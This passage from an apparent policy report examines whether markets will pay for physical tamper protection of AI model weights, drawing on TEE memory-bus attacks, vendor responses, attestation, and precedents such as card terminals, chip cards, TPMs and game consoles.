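Intel and AMD both replied that they did not promise that their products would protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) pointed to a paper it published in 2021 and said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigations, the same answer it had given about related research in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

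AMD has fixed at least one other flaw outside the same threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the flaw, which requires physical access, and AMD released fixes in December 2025. The difference is probably cost, since AMD could fix that flaw with an update, whereas Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in chips it had already sold.

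That encryption is weaker than it used to be. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version gave up some of the protection to reach a terabyte. Buyers can measure memory and speed before they pay, but not resistance to a physical attack. A manufacturer in Akerlof's model would cut the quality that customers can't see. The change also has an innocent explanation, since a TEE limited to 512 megabytes would be useless for most server software, let alone a large model.

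Intel has not hidden the weakness. Intel (2026) sets out in a technical paper what its memory protection does in its two modes:

| What the attacker tries to do | By software | By physical attack, basic mode | By physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Alter the data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Put back old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

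According to a footnote, "partly" means that the protection works against an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, but not against one who can watch it change. A buyer who finds page 18 of this paper will know roughly as much about the protection as Intel does.

The advertising is less precise. On its product page, NVIDIA promises "hardware-level protection" for data, model weights and inference. An engineer will understand this as protection that hardware provides against software, but a bank's purchasing department could easily take it to cover attacks on the hardware too. Intel (2026), in its annual platform security report, promotes features that let enterprises "mitigate current threats and proactively address emerging attack vectors". Neither statement is false, but NVIDIA excludes physical attack in technical documents written for specialists rather than on the product page.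 Chutes, which rents out confidential GPUs, tells its readers that NVIDIA considers a probe on the circuit board out of scope.

Specialists have trouble as well. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University had to piece together how NVIDIA's GPU protection works, because the system is proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect. If understanding the product takes a research project, an ordinary customer can't be expected to compare it with a competitor's.

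### Has the hardware improved?

Some newer hardware may be stronger, but buyers have little evidence to judge it by. Intel offers the stronger mode in the table on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and says it can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel does not make the same claim about WireTap or TEE.fail.

AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors. The company had previously called physical attacks out of scope, so the listing suggests that it thinks some customers care about them. AMD doesn't specify in the list which attacks the feature stops. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, the largest chip in the family was due in the last quarter of 2026, and the full range in 2027. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considered it unrealistic to wait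 for robust hardware fixes.

StorageReview says the link encryption in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack covers every bus. That doesn't prove the rack would resist such attacks, because the Intel and AMD servers encrypted their memory traffic too. Racks described in the same terms could differ greatly in strength, so a buyer would have to know what kind of encryption the rack uses on each connection and whether anyone outside NVIDIA has attacked it.

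### Unmet demand, or no demand?

The attacks can support opposite conclusions about the market. One is that buyers want physical protection and can't get it. Before the attacks, a customer might have believed that confidential computing already protected against a dishonest technician. The attacks showed that it doesn't, so a supplier that added this protection should be able to charge for it. After TEE.fail, Elod, a user of Intel's support forum, asked whether a physical audit and "physical sealing (by lock and key)" could ensure that nobody had taken a server's key before the sealing. This is almost an explicit request for tamper evidence, but it comes from only one person.

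The other conclusion is that buyers don't care. Intel and AMD declined to fix the problem, apparently without losing important customers over it. Apple extended its private cloud to Google's datacenters in June 2026, eight months after TEE.fail, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing a TEE-based service for businesses. Neither company would likely have done this if physical attacks had frightened large buyers away from confidential computing.

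Large buyers may care about physical access but already get their protection from the datacenter's guards, cameras and locked cages. This explanation fits the evidence better than the other two. Such security makes a $1,000 attack much more expensive, because the attacker must first get inside and then work on a running machine unnoticed. Consistent with this, Intel tells customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". For these buyers, an enclosure adds little to the security they already have, so its value is small.

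Showing real demand for enclosures would take different evidence, such as a large tender that specifies one, a developer that turns down a sale for lack of one, or a host that charges more because it has one. There appear to be no public examples of any of these.

### Networks run by strangers

Some blockchain networks are a useful test because they can't rely on guards. They let strangers run the computers and use TEEs to keep those strangers from reading users' secrets or cheating. These operators have physical access to the hardware and may profit directly from what they read. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* warned in June 2025, before the attacks, that such TEEs could be protecting millions of dollars even though their manufacturers excluded sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models.

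The researchers attacked these networks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a company building a blockchain on TEEs, the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a system for confidential transactions, and received the secret that its confidentiality depends on. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum blockchain, could profit undetected from other people's transactions.

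The networks responded mainly by restricting who could take part. Every network that published a response either already had controls on its operators beyond attestation or added them afterwards. The same article says, "Everyone moved to permissioned. Or was already there." Secret Network now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they are in its cloud. Other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. Secret Labs, the company behind the network, told users after TEE.fail that no action was needed and that "Neither data nor funds are at risk".

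So the buyers with the most to fear from physical access chose trusted buildings over stronger enclosures. This is only weak evidence against a large hidden demand for enclosures, because nobody was selling a suitable one and none of these networks could afford to commission a new server chip. Chuang and colleagues give Secret Network's market value as $57 million, about a tenth of the cost of designing a leading AI chip.

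There are a few signs of interest in stronger protection. Secret, NEAR and two other networks backed Proof of Cloud, a shared register of which providers hold which processors. Sakurai lists tamper-evident radio tags among the measures Proof of Cloud can require before registering a machine. So far only the first stage operates, in which human witnesses check each machine, and that is slow. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips whose keys come from physical variations that probing tends to destroy. One part of that work alone is a four-year program.

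The networks' solution doesn't transfer well to a developer that runs its model on customers' premises. A signed statement that the machine is in a trusted building helps if the developer rents from Microsoft. If the model runs in a customer's own building, the statement only confirms that the machine is somewhere the customer can physically access it, which is what worried the developer.

### Can a careful company prove that it is careful?

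Akerlof expected markets to develop institutions that reveal quality, such as guarantees, brands and certificates. Attestation looks like an unusually good one because customers can check it automatically each time a program starts. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) argues that buyers can now verify their security cryptographically instead of relying on "contractual trust with cloud providers". A company that invests in good security could then show it to buyers, charge for it, and take business from careless rivals.

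Attestation largely lets buyers tell strong software protection from weak. Suppose a careful host and a careless one both promise that their administrators can't read customers' data. Without attestation, a customer has only the promises and will pay both the same. With it, a host that runs unapproved software can't produce the right fingerprint, so customers can identify the careful host. The check can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a 2026 result from ETH Zurich in which a malicious cloud host could forge AMD's attestation using software alone. But manufacturers can often patch such flaws.

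The claim fails for physical security, because attestation can't detect a probe on the board. A server with a probe attached runs the approved software and produces the same signed statement as one without. The economist Michael Spence showed that a signal separates good sellers from bad only if it costs the bad ones more, but here a host with no guards sends the same signal at the same cost as a host with excellent guards. Customers therefore can't tell strong physical security from weak, like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market.

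Several schemes try to fill the gap by adding the name of whoever holds the machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a common format for it. Sakurai's scheme does something similar for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds only about five milliseconds to the check. *Mind the Gap*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes a third scheme, which combines evidence from the chip manufacturer and the datacenter's operator.

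These schemes stop a thief from passing off his own server as one of Google's. They are inexpensive, and a developer that sends its weights to rented machines has good reason to insist on one. But they only prove which organization holds a machine, not that the machine is secure. Sakurai's threat model assumes that the attacker can't touch the named organization's machines, so it doesn't cover a bribed technician who works there. The customer ends up relying on the organization's brand, which favors the largest cloud companies, because a small host with better physical security than Google's would still have no way to prove it.

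### Certificates and hired burglars

An accredited laboratory examines a device's physical protection for FIPS 140-3 certification, and buyers can see from the level on the certificate whether the device only shows tampering or erases its secrets. In the example with strong and weak enclosures, the strong one could then sell for up to $4,000 if buyers trusted the laboratory. However, the standard was written for devices that hold keys, and no equivalent suits an accelerator that draws a kilowatt. Certification also takes time, and if it comes a year or more after a chip goes on sale, buyers are already replacing the chip.

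A certificate can also mislead if it covers only part of the system. A supplier might truthfully advertise a level 3 device for the key while the weights sit in an accelerator with no enclosure. Buyers have to ask which parts the certificate covers. Certifiers can help by rejecting broad claims of protection. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, found that confidential computing alone does not meet one of the requirements of SecNumCloud, its scheme for approving cloud services. It advises users to adopt the technology only when the expected benefits exceed the development costs.

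Independent red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a product, can reveal weaknesses that a checklist misses, and large buyers can demand it. Google (2023) reviewed the security of Intel's TDX, the TEE on Intel's servers, which it wanted to use in its own cloud. TEE.fail defeated TDX two and a half years later. That doesn't make the review worthless, but it supports Grigg's point that one burglar's failure is little evidence that the next will fail. Red-team results are also hard to compare, because a week's work by two people and a year's work by twenty both count as a red-team exercise.

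Common rules would help buyers tell strong protection from weak. Among the priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected from experts, specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. Baker and colleagues, who do not sell red-teaming, also call for it, perhaps through a government-run contest. They also recommend that designs for on-chip tamper protection be openly published and heavily vetted.

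A manufacturer could make its claim more believable by offering a prize to anyone who extracts a key from its enclosure. Suppose the prize is $1 million, and outsiders have a 50% chance of succeeding within a year if the enclosure is weak but a 2% chance if it is strong. The prize would cost the maker of a weak enclosure $500,000 a year on average and the maker of a strong one $20,000, so only the second can comfortably offer it. This is the cost difference that Spence's theory requires. The prize is evidence of protection against hobbyists and academics, but not against intelligence agencies, which would keep a successful attack secret rather than claim the money.

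Common attestation standards would make products easier to compare, but would not add information that the hardware doesn't collect. Intel now offers a service that checks an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU together, so customers don't have to combine two reports (Intel, 2026). If someone has forged the processor's part, the combined report contains the forgery too.

A PUF enclosure loses its signing key when breached, so attestation would reveal a break-in on a machine that had one. The manufacturer would still need laboratory testing or a prize contest to convince buyers that a breach destroys the key, and it would have to build the enclosure first.

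## Did earlier secure hardware spread through the market alone?

Private companies have spread secure hardware widely without a government mandate, but seldom because each buyer wanted it. More often, a company that controlled something others needed required them to have the hardware in order to use it. Of the five cases below, game consoles and pay television are most like an ordinary purchase, because the companies that paid for the protection were the ones losing money to theft.

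| Hardware | Who lost money in an attack | Who paid for the hardware | What triggered adoption | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card terminals and payment HSMs | Mostly the banks that issued the cards | Shops, and the banks that handle payments | Card networks' rules, from 2002 | 128 million approved terminals shipped in 2024 |
| Chip cards in the United States | Issuing banks; after 2015, also shops without chip terminals | Issuing banks (cards) and shops (terminals) | Card networks moved the losses | Nearly 90% of in-person credit and debit payments by 2022 |
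| Trusted Platform Modules (key-storing chips in PCs) | Computer owners | PC makers and their customers | Microsoft's requirements for Windows | Nearly all new Windows PCs |
| Intel SGX (a TEE) in consumer processors | Film studios, in its best-known use | Intel and PC buyers | Copy-protection rules for 4K discs | Five generations of processors, then withdrawn |
| Game consoles and pay television | Console makers and broadcasters | The same companies | Piracy | Standard in major consoles and pay-TV receivers |

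### Card terminals and HSMs

When a customer types a PIN in a shop, the terminal sends it to the shop's bank, called the acquirer, and a network such as Visa carries it to the bank that issued the card. A thief who bugs the terminal can copy cards and empty accounts. The issuing banks bear most of that loss, so the shop has little reason to pay extra for a terminal that resists bugging.

The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that before 2004 individual manufacturers decided how to prevent and detect tampering. But Visa had begun to require tests at independent laboratories in April 2002, after several problems with substandard terminals, according to ATM Marketplace's *Visa adds testing requirement for ATM PEDs* (2004). By August 2004, three laboratories had approved 43 devices from 17 manufacturers, so the difficulty of making a protected terminal was evidently not the obstacle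 to wider use.

The requirements then grew stricter. Visa's *PIN Entry Device Requirements* (2018) explains that the first version of the industry's standard required tamper evidence, and the second required terminals to detect intrusion and destroy their contents, including keys. A broken seal doesn't recover a stolen PIN, so the networks had the same reason to want this as a weight owner would. Visa also gave shops until July 2010 to retire staffed terminals that no laboratory had tested. An acquirer that deploys an unapproved terminal is liable for any resulting PIN thefts.

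Payment hardware security modules (HSMs) had an easier start because the banks' own money was at risk. Banks began buying them in the 1970s to protect PINs at cash machines. The card industry's standards body published its first HSM standard in April 2009, and the industry's PIN rules now accept devices approved under that standard or certified to at least level 3 of FIPS 140. In October 2023 Visa stopped proactively checking that companies follow the PIN rules, but it kept the rules and the liability for breaking them.

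The Nilson Report's *POS Terminal Manufacturer Shipments Worldwide* (2025) reports 128.1 million approved terminals for 2024. This figure measures how far the protection has spread but doesn't show how well it works. In 2006 Shell stopped accepting chip-and-PIN payments at British petrol stations for some months after criminals tampered with terminals there. Manufacturers also choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives the laboratories some reason to be lenient.

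### Chip cards before and after October 2015

A thief can copy a magnetic stripe because it holds the same data at every purchase, whereas a payment chip produces a new code each time, which makes a working copy very hard to produce. Card companies developed the standard for these chips, called EMV, in the 1990s, and by the end of 2012 there were 1.62 billion chip cards in 80 countries. But ATM Marketplace found chips in only 0.03% of American transactions in the first transaction figures from EMVCo, the body that runs the standard.

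Card fraud was large enough to matter. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) puts American credit card fraud losses at $5.33 billion in 2012 and the cost of switching to chips at $6 billion to $8 billion, or less than two years of those losses. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of chips, because they do not stop fraud in online purchases. Adoption was difficult because merchants would pay about 75% of the cost, while issuers bore about 60% of all fraud losses and most of the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops.

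In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced a rule that would take effect on 1 October 2015. If a counterfeiter copied a chip card and used the copy in a shop that had no chip terminal, the shop would bear the loss instead of the issuing bank. If both the bank and the shop had upgraded to chip technology, or neither had, the bank would still pay.

Suppose a shop takes $2 million a year in card payments, and $9 in every $10,000 is counterfeit fraud. The Kansas City Fed, part of the American central bank, calculated that rate for debit networks like Visa's and Mastercard's in 2015. The fraud comes to $1,800 a year, and five chip terminals at $300 each cost $1,500. Before the rule changed, spending that $1,500 would have saved money for the customers' banks. Afterwards, once those customers had chip cards, the shop could recover the cost within a year.

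Chips accounted for 1.98% of American in-person card transactions at the end of 2015 and 18.61% a year later (Stewart, *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*). The number of chip cards rose from 394 million to 675 million over the same year. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chips in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. Worldwide, chips now account for 97% of card transactions (EMVCo, *Deployment Statistics*).

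Petrol stations provide a useful comparison because the card networks shifted fraud losses to them for purchases inside the shop in 2015, but repeatedly postponed the change for pumps. *EMV Readiness at Fuel Pump Still Lags* (2020), published by NACS, the trade association for American convenience stores, cites a 2019 survey in which 86% of sites could take chip cards in the shop but only 14% could at the pumps. Counterfeit fraud at pumps exceeded $300 million that year, according to NACS's *Retail Fueling Industry Prepares for EMV Liability Shift*, but the card companies bore those losses. In the 2019 survey, 43% of respondents said upgrading wasn't worth the expense, whereas none said so in early 2020, when they expected the new rule to take effect within months.

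Upgrading a pump also costs more than replacing a terminal on a counter, so the rule does not explain the whole gap. When the losses shifted to fuel merchants in April 2021, only 48% of those surveyed by ACI Worldwide (2021) were ready.

The effect on fraud is less clear than the effect on adoption. Visa reported that the dollar value of counterfeit fraud fell by 62% across all American merchants between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87% at those that had upgraded. But the Kansas City Fed found that on debit networks like Visa's, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. On networks that traditionally use a PIN, it fell from $3.20 to $1.70. Visa's figures include credit cards and stop two years earlier, which may explain part of the difference. The Kansas City Fed suspects that criminals copied stripes onto cards with deliberately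 damaged chips, so that terminals would read the stripe instead.

In *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud*, Cooper and Zywicki credit the US switch to chip cards to private action, not a government mandate. This is true but incomplete. Governments had pushed the change in several other countries, but individual US shops and banks had not switched by themselves. It took four card networks choosing the same date, and merchants sued them, calling the coordination anti-competitive. The law also helped give banks a reason to stop fraud. A federal rule limits a debit card holder's loss to $50 if the holder reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. Without such limits, banks could have left more of the loss with their customers, who had no say over terminals.

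### TPMs and SGX

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip, or an equivalent part of the processor, that stores keys and records which software a computer loaded at startup. An industry alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM began work on it in 1999, and PC makers soon put TPMs in business laptops. In 2007, Microsoft's disk encryption became able to use a TPM, and the Defense Department told its buyers to choose computers that had one. Most other owners never used theirs. Software companies couldn't rely on TPMs because many customers lacked one or had switched it off, and customers had no reason to want one because little software used it.

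Microsoft ended this standoff by requiring TPMs. From July 2016, makers of new Windows 10 computers had to include a current one, and from October 2021, installing Windows 11 officially required one. That year Lansweeper, which inventories business computers, found that only about 53% of the workstations it checked met the TPM requirement. By July 2025, Windows 11 was running on just over half of the world's Windows desktops, according to StatCounter, which measures web traffic.

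Once TPMs were common, other companies found uses for them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) notes that many multiplayer games now use TPMs to prevent cheating. This gives some support for mandating secure hardware before there is demand for it.

Microsoft could require TPMs because they cost very little, but such cheap chips provide only modest physical protection. In 2024 a hobbyist used a device costing less than $10 to tap the wires between a laptop's processor and its separate TPM, and got the disk encryption key in under a minute. The computer's owner, not Microsoft, bears most of the loss from such a theft.

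Intel introduced SGX, a TEE, in consumer processors in 2015, according to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*. The one use ordinary buyers might notice was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC, for which the Blu-ray Disc Association's copy-protection rules required SGX, according to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*. Film studios stood to lose from piracy, and they could deny their discs to any player that didn't comply.

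They had no such power over Intel. The company removed SGX from its consumer processors from the 11th generation on, and Intel confirms that these processors cannot play the discs. CyberLink, which makes a leading software player, said that supporting them on newer processors was "no longer practicable", according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips*. Few people play 4K discs on a PC, so Intel probably lost few sales. Researchers had also found many flaws in SGX, which made it expensive to maintain.

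Intel kept SGX only in its server processors, because cloud companies had customers who would pay for confidentiality.

### Consoles and pay television

Console makers typically earn little or nothing on the console and make their money from games. A Microsoft executive testified in 2021 that the company had never made a profit on selling an Xbox. Console makers lose revenue when owners play copied games, and they can't use guards or cameras to prevent it because owners have the machines at home for as long as they like.

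The original Xbox, released in 2001, was weak against attacks by its owner. Within months, Andrew Huang, then a graduate student, read a secret key from the wires between two of its chips. Microsoft kept the keys inside the processor of its next console and encrypted parts of the memory. It went further with the Xbox One in 2013. According to a 2019 talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, the designers assumed that the owner was the attacker and trusted nothing outside the main processor. They aimed to make an attack cost at least as much as ten games, or about $600. Nobody publicly extracted the console's main secrets for at least ten years.

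AMD made the processor for Microsoft's console, so it can build physical protection. Yet it tells buyers of its server processors that physical attacks are outside the threat model. Microsoft had lost money to piracy, made protection part of the order, and went on to sell an estimated 58 million consoles.

Pay-television companies also paid for their own protection. A broadcaster sends the same encrypted signal to everyone, and a tamper-resistant smart card in each receiver supplies the keys. Pirates sold altered cards that unlocked every channel. In January 2001 DirecTV, a broadcaster that eventually had around 20 million American subscribers, transmitted code that permanently disabled pirate cards, reportedly about 100,000 of them. It later replaced its customers' cards with a new design.

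Even here the companies also relied on the law. A 1998 American law banned the sale of devices that bypass such protection, and DirecTV sued thousands of people for buying pirate equipment. Still, nobody had to order these companies to protect their products. They could count the pirates, estimate the lost revenue, and see whether a new card brought it back.

### RAND's comparison of American security regimes

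RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) seems to point to a gloomier conclusion about markets. It describes eight sets of rules that make companies in several American industries meet security standards: those for chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defense contracts, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. The text counts only seven, which matches the report's detailed comparison, where the cloud program is left out.

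Mitch and colleagues report that the founders of these eight regimes thought market forces would not produce adequate safeguards. This overstates the case for three of them, whose rules for contractors and cloud companies protect the government's own data. Mitch and colleagues say the purpose of those rules is to let the government share that data safely, not to correct a market failure. The founders' view of markets therefore matters mainly for the other five.

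A study of compliance regimes also can't show how often markets fail, because it leaves out the industries where the market worked. If companies buy enough protection unprompted, as game console makers did, nobody founds a regime and the industry never enters the sample. Even where a regime exists, its founders may have been wrong to believe that the market would fail. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to say which regimes produce the best security.

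Two of the eight cases are more informative because industry groups started them. The electricity companies' group, NERC, ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress authorized it to penalize violators. The card industry's rules are still private. A likely reason is that card networks can stop a shop that breaks the rules from taking cards, whereas disconnecting a power company from the grid would harm its customers and neighbors.

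Private enforcement can also be unreliable. Independent tests found that some scanning tools used to check compliance with payment card security rules missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

### Is anyone in AI placed like the card networks?

In each successful private case, the company setting the terms controlled access to something the others could hardly do without. Strong physical protection came where that company also lost money to attackers or acted for those who did. Visa fits this description, since its member banks owned it until 2008. So do the insurers who paid ransomware claims and then refused to cover customers without multi-factor authentication. Microsoft controlled access but bore little of the loss, and it settled for a cheap chip. The film studios were losing money but had no control over Intel. Five cases can't establish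 a rule, particularly as hardware that never found buyers leaves few records, but they suggest looking for companies in AI that have both this control and a stake in the losses.

NVIDIA is best placed to make tamper protection standard in AI accelerators, much as Microsoft made the TPM standard in new PCs. CNAS observes that chips from a few leading firms already have many of the features needed for stronger security. But NVIDIA doesn't lose profits when someone steals a developer's weights, and a tamper-evident enclosure would cost far more than a TPM. Some of NVIDIA's largest customers also design their own accelerators, so they could stop buying from NVIDIA more easily than PC makers could abandon Windows.

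Cloud companies are in roughly the same position as the shops, because they hold the machines but most of the loss from a theft falls on someone else. A developer could try to copy the 2015 rule with a contract term requiring any host without an approved enclosure to pay if the weights leak from its site.

That would be much harder to enforce than the card rule. A card network knows which terminal accepted a counterfeit card, but a stolen file does not normally show where it came from. A developer might plant a different watermark in each host's copy, although a thief could try to remove it. A shop can pay $1,800 a year for fraud, but a bank running one copy of a model can't realistically promise to pay $2 billion. Developers would also have to agree on similar terms, or hosts would favor the most lenient developer. RAND's options for AI include an industry-run certificate, but Mitch and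 colleagues expect weak incentives to join.

AI developers lose money if their models are stolen, and they can refuse to send weights to anyone whose hardware they don't trust. Of these developers, Google is closest to the position Microsoft was in with the Xbox, because it owns leading models, designs its own accelerators and runs its own datacenters. It could specify a tamper-evident enclosure without having to persuade a chipmaker that has other customers.

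But Google guards its own accelerators, while an attacker can keep a console at home. Shop terminals and pay-TV cards are also in places that the company at risk cannot watch. These precedents are therefore much better evidence of demand for tamper-responsive hardware on customers' premises than in a developer's own datacenters. Piracy and card fraud also happened every day, in amounts that companies could measure. No developer has a comparable record of stolen weights to justify the expense.

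On-premises sales are also too few as yet to spread the design cost over many units. If an enclosure cost $100 million to develop, that would be 78 cents for each card terminal shipped in 2024. For a developer with 100 on-premises customers, each running one rack of 72 GPUs, it would be almost $14,000 per GPU, nearly half the price of a $30,000 chip.

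## Why might private spending fall short, and what could close the gap?

A developer deciding whether to buy protection weighs the price against what it would lose if its weights were stolen. But stolen weights can also hurt people who have never dealt with the developer, and the developer has little financial reason to count their losses. Economists call such harm an externality. As a result, protection can be well worth its price to society even when the developer would lose money by buying it.

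In the invented example, protected hardware costs the developer $100 million a year and saves it only $80 million, by cutting the annual chance of a $2 billion theft from 5% to 1%. If the theft would cost society $20 billion in total, because the thief uses the model to break into hospitals and banks, the same four-point reduction is worth $800 million a year to society, eight times the price of the hardware. The developer still wouldn't buy the hardware, because $720 million of that benefit would go to other people.

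The developer would lose only $20 million a year by buying the hardware, so any incentive worth slightly more than that would persuade it to buy. Society would then be $700 million a year better off after paying for the hardware.

A developer would need a larger incentive to pay for an enclosure. In the example, people who can touch the machines account for one of the five points of risk, so stopping all of them is worth $200 million a year to society and $20 million to the developer. If an enclosure also cost $100 million a year, its benefit to society would still exceed its cost, but the developer's benefit would fall $80 million short of that cost.

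Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou (2015) extended the Gordon-Loeb model to include harm to others (externalities) and found that it justifies extra spending of at most 37% of the expected harm. In the example, that harm is $900 million a year (5% of $18 billion), so the limit on extra spending is about $330 million a year. This limit depends on the same assumptions as the original model's limit, and they can fail for all-or-nothing protections such as enclosures.

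### How much harm would a theft do to other people?

The $20 billion figure is a guess, and nobody has a good way to improve on it. Mitch and colleagues point out that there is little precedent showing how a security failure at an AI company could seriously harm society, whereas regulators of nuclear plants and power grids can learn from past failures.

There are reasons to expect stolen weights to cause some harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Gekker and colleagues cite research in which training on fairly few examples removed these safeguards and left the model's abilities intact. A thief with the weights could do the same. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its newest model might help someone develop biological weapons. Others have been much less worried. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of an AI catastrophe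 "preposterously ridiculous", though he was talking about far weaker models.

The relevant harm is what a thief can do with the stolen model but not with a freely available one. If a freely available model will have the same dangerous abilities in six months, the theft brings the harm forward by six months. That could still be damaging, because defenders would have less time to fix the flaws the model can find.

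For a model with no dangerous abilities, the externality of theft may even be positive. If a thief publishes the weights, the developer loses profits, but its customers can get the same answers for less. Much of the $2 billion loss is a transfer from the developer to its customers and rivals. Society still loses something if developers invest less in their next models, but it has no obvious reason to pay for more protection than the developer would choose. The externality argument is therefore much stronger for dangerous models than for AI models in general.

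Developers also bear more of the harm than the example suggests. If investigators traced a disaster to a stolen model, its developer could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers. But they would be unlikely to trace it if a foreign intelligence agency had used the model quietly. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. That limit matters little if a very large developer faces a $20 billion loss, but it matters a lot if a start-up does.

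The hardware also has to prevent theft, not just change how it happens. Suppose half of the thieves it blocks succeed in another way, such as by bribing an engineer who can change the approved program. The chance of theft then falls only from 5% to 3%, which is worth $400 million a year to society and $40 million to the developer. Society should still want the hardware unless more than seven-eighths of the blocked thieves get the weights some other way, but the case for the $100 million enclosure fails if more than half do.

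### What if a rival doesn't slow down?

Competition can stop developers from buying protection even when it would pay for itself. Suppose the price of the hardware falls to $60 million a year, $20 million less than it saves a developer. If only one of two rivals buys it, the buyer's service becomes slower or more expensive, and the buyer loses $50 million a year in profit to the other.

| | Rival buys | Rival doesn't buy |
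|---|---|---|
| **Developer buys** | Developer gains $20 million | Developer loses $30 million |
| **Developer doesn't buy** | Developer gains $50 million | No change |

The developer is better off not buying, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither buys. A rule requiring both to buy would make each $20 million a year better off, even if theft harmed nobody else. Developers in this position should welcome regulation, unlike those in the original example, who would each lose $20 million a year by complying.

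Mitch and colleagues think AI companies may behave this way. They cite former employees of leading AI companies who said the companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down. These accounts are evidence about attitudes in 2024, and they don't show that any company rejected a particular protection for this reason.

The size of the disadvantage depends on what the developer is protecting. Well-tuned confidential computing slows a running model by a few percent, and few customers would leave over that. But a three-month training run would finish about nine days late at the slowdown of about 10% that Asad and Grunseid measured. If being ahead earns the developer an extra $500 million a month, the delay would cost about $150 million. The competitive argument is therefore fairly weak for models already serving customers and much stronger for models in training,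 whose theft would also cost the developer most.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that competition could instead encourage confidential computing. A company can use attestation to prove that it has adopted the technology, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. This argument makes sense when customers want their own data protected, but it is weaker for model weights, because a customer gains little from knowing that the developer's model is safe from theft.

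### The case against intervention

Mitch and colleagues also give the argument for leaving developers alone. Developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their intellectual property. Several have published security policies that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many have the money and expertise to keep those promises without government help.

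Reputation is a weak incentive against secret theft, because customers can't punish a loss they never hear about. Published policies help more, but most are promises that the company can rewrite. Customer demand may be the best remedy. If a few banks insist on confidential computing for their data and bring in an extra $20 million a year in profit, their business closes the gap in the example without any law. Banks won't close the gap for a tamper-evident enclosure, because hardly any of them have asked for one.

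Intervention could also do damage. Strict rules might keep small companies out of the market, slow down all the companies they cover, and help competitors in countries such as China that face no similar rules. The risk to small companies is manageable because a rule could apply only to the few developers that train the most capable models.

The concern about foreign competitors is harder to dismiss. If progress slowed in proportion to computing, a 2% slowdown would set a developer back about seven days a year. For a developer with a four-month lead, cutting the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1% would save about five days of lead a year on average, so the protection would shorten its lead overall. If the hardware instead cut the chance of theft from 20% to 4%, it would save about 19 days, and concern about foreign competitors would become a reason to require it.

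### What did the experts behind *AI Security Priorities* conclude?

The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues is the most direct attempt to compare these protections with other uses of the same effort. The researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited and drew up a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added projects and scored each one's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the serious efforts that already existed.

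The gap in importance scores between confidential computing (ranked fourth) and the tamper-resistant secure weight module (ranked eighth) means very little. The researchers converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The published averages and spreads are consistent with 11 scores for confidential computing and 13 for the module, including four 5s for each. If one more expert had given the module a 5 instead of a 4, the two would have been almost level.

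Both did badly on cost-effectiveness. Among the 20 projects with published scores, confidential computing came last with 0.02, and the module tied with two others just above it at 0.03. A shared library of security guidance came first with 2.29, although the experts thought it much less important. The formula is:

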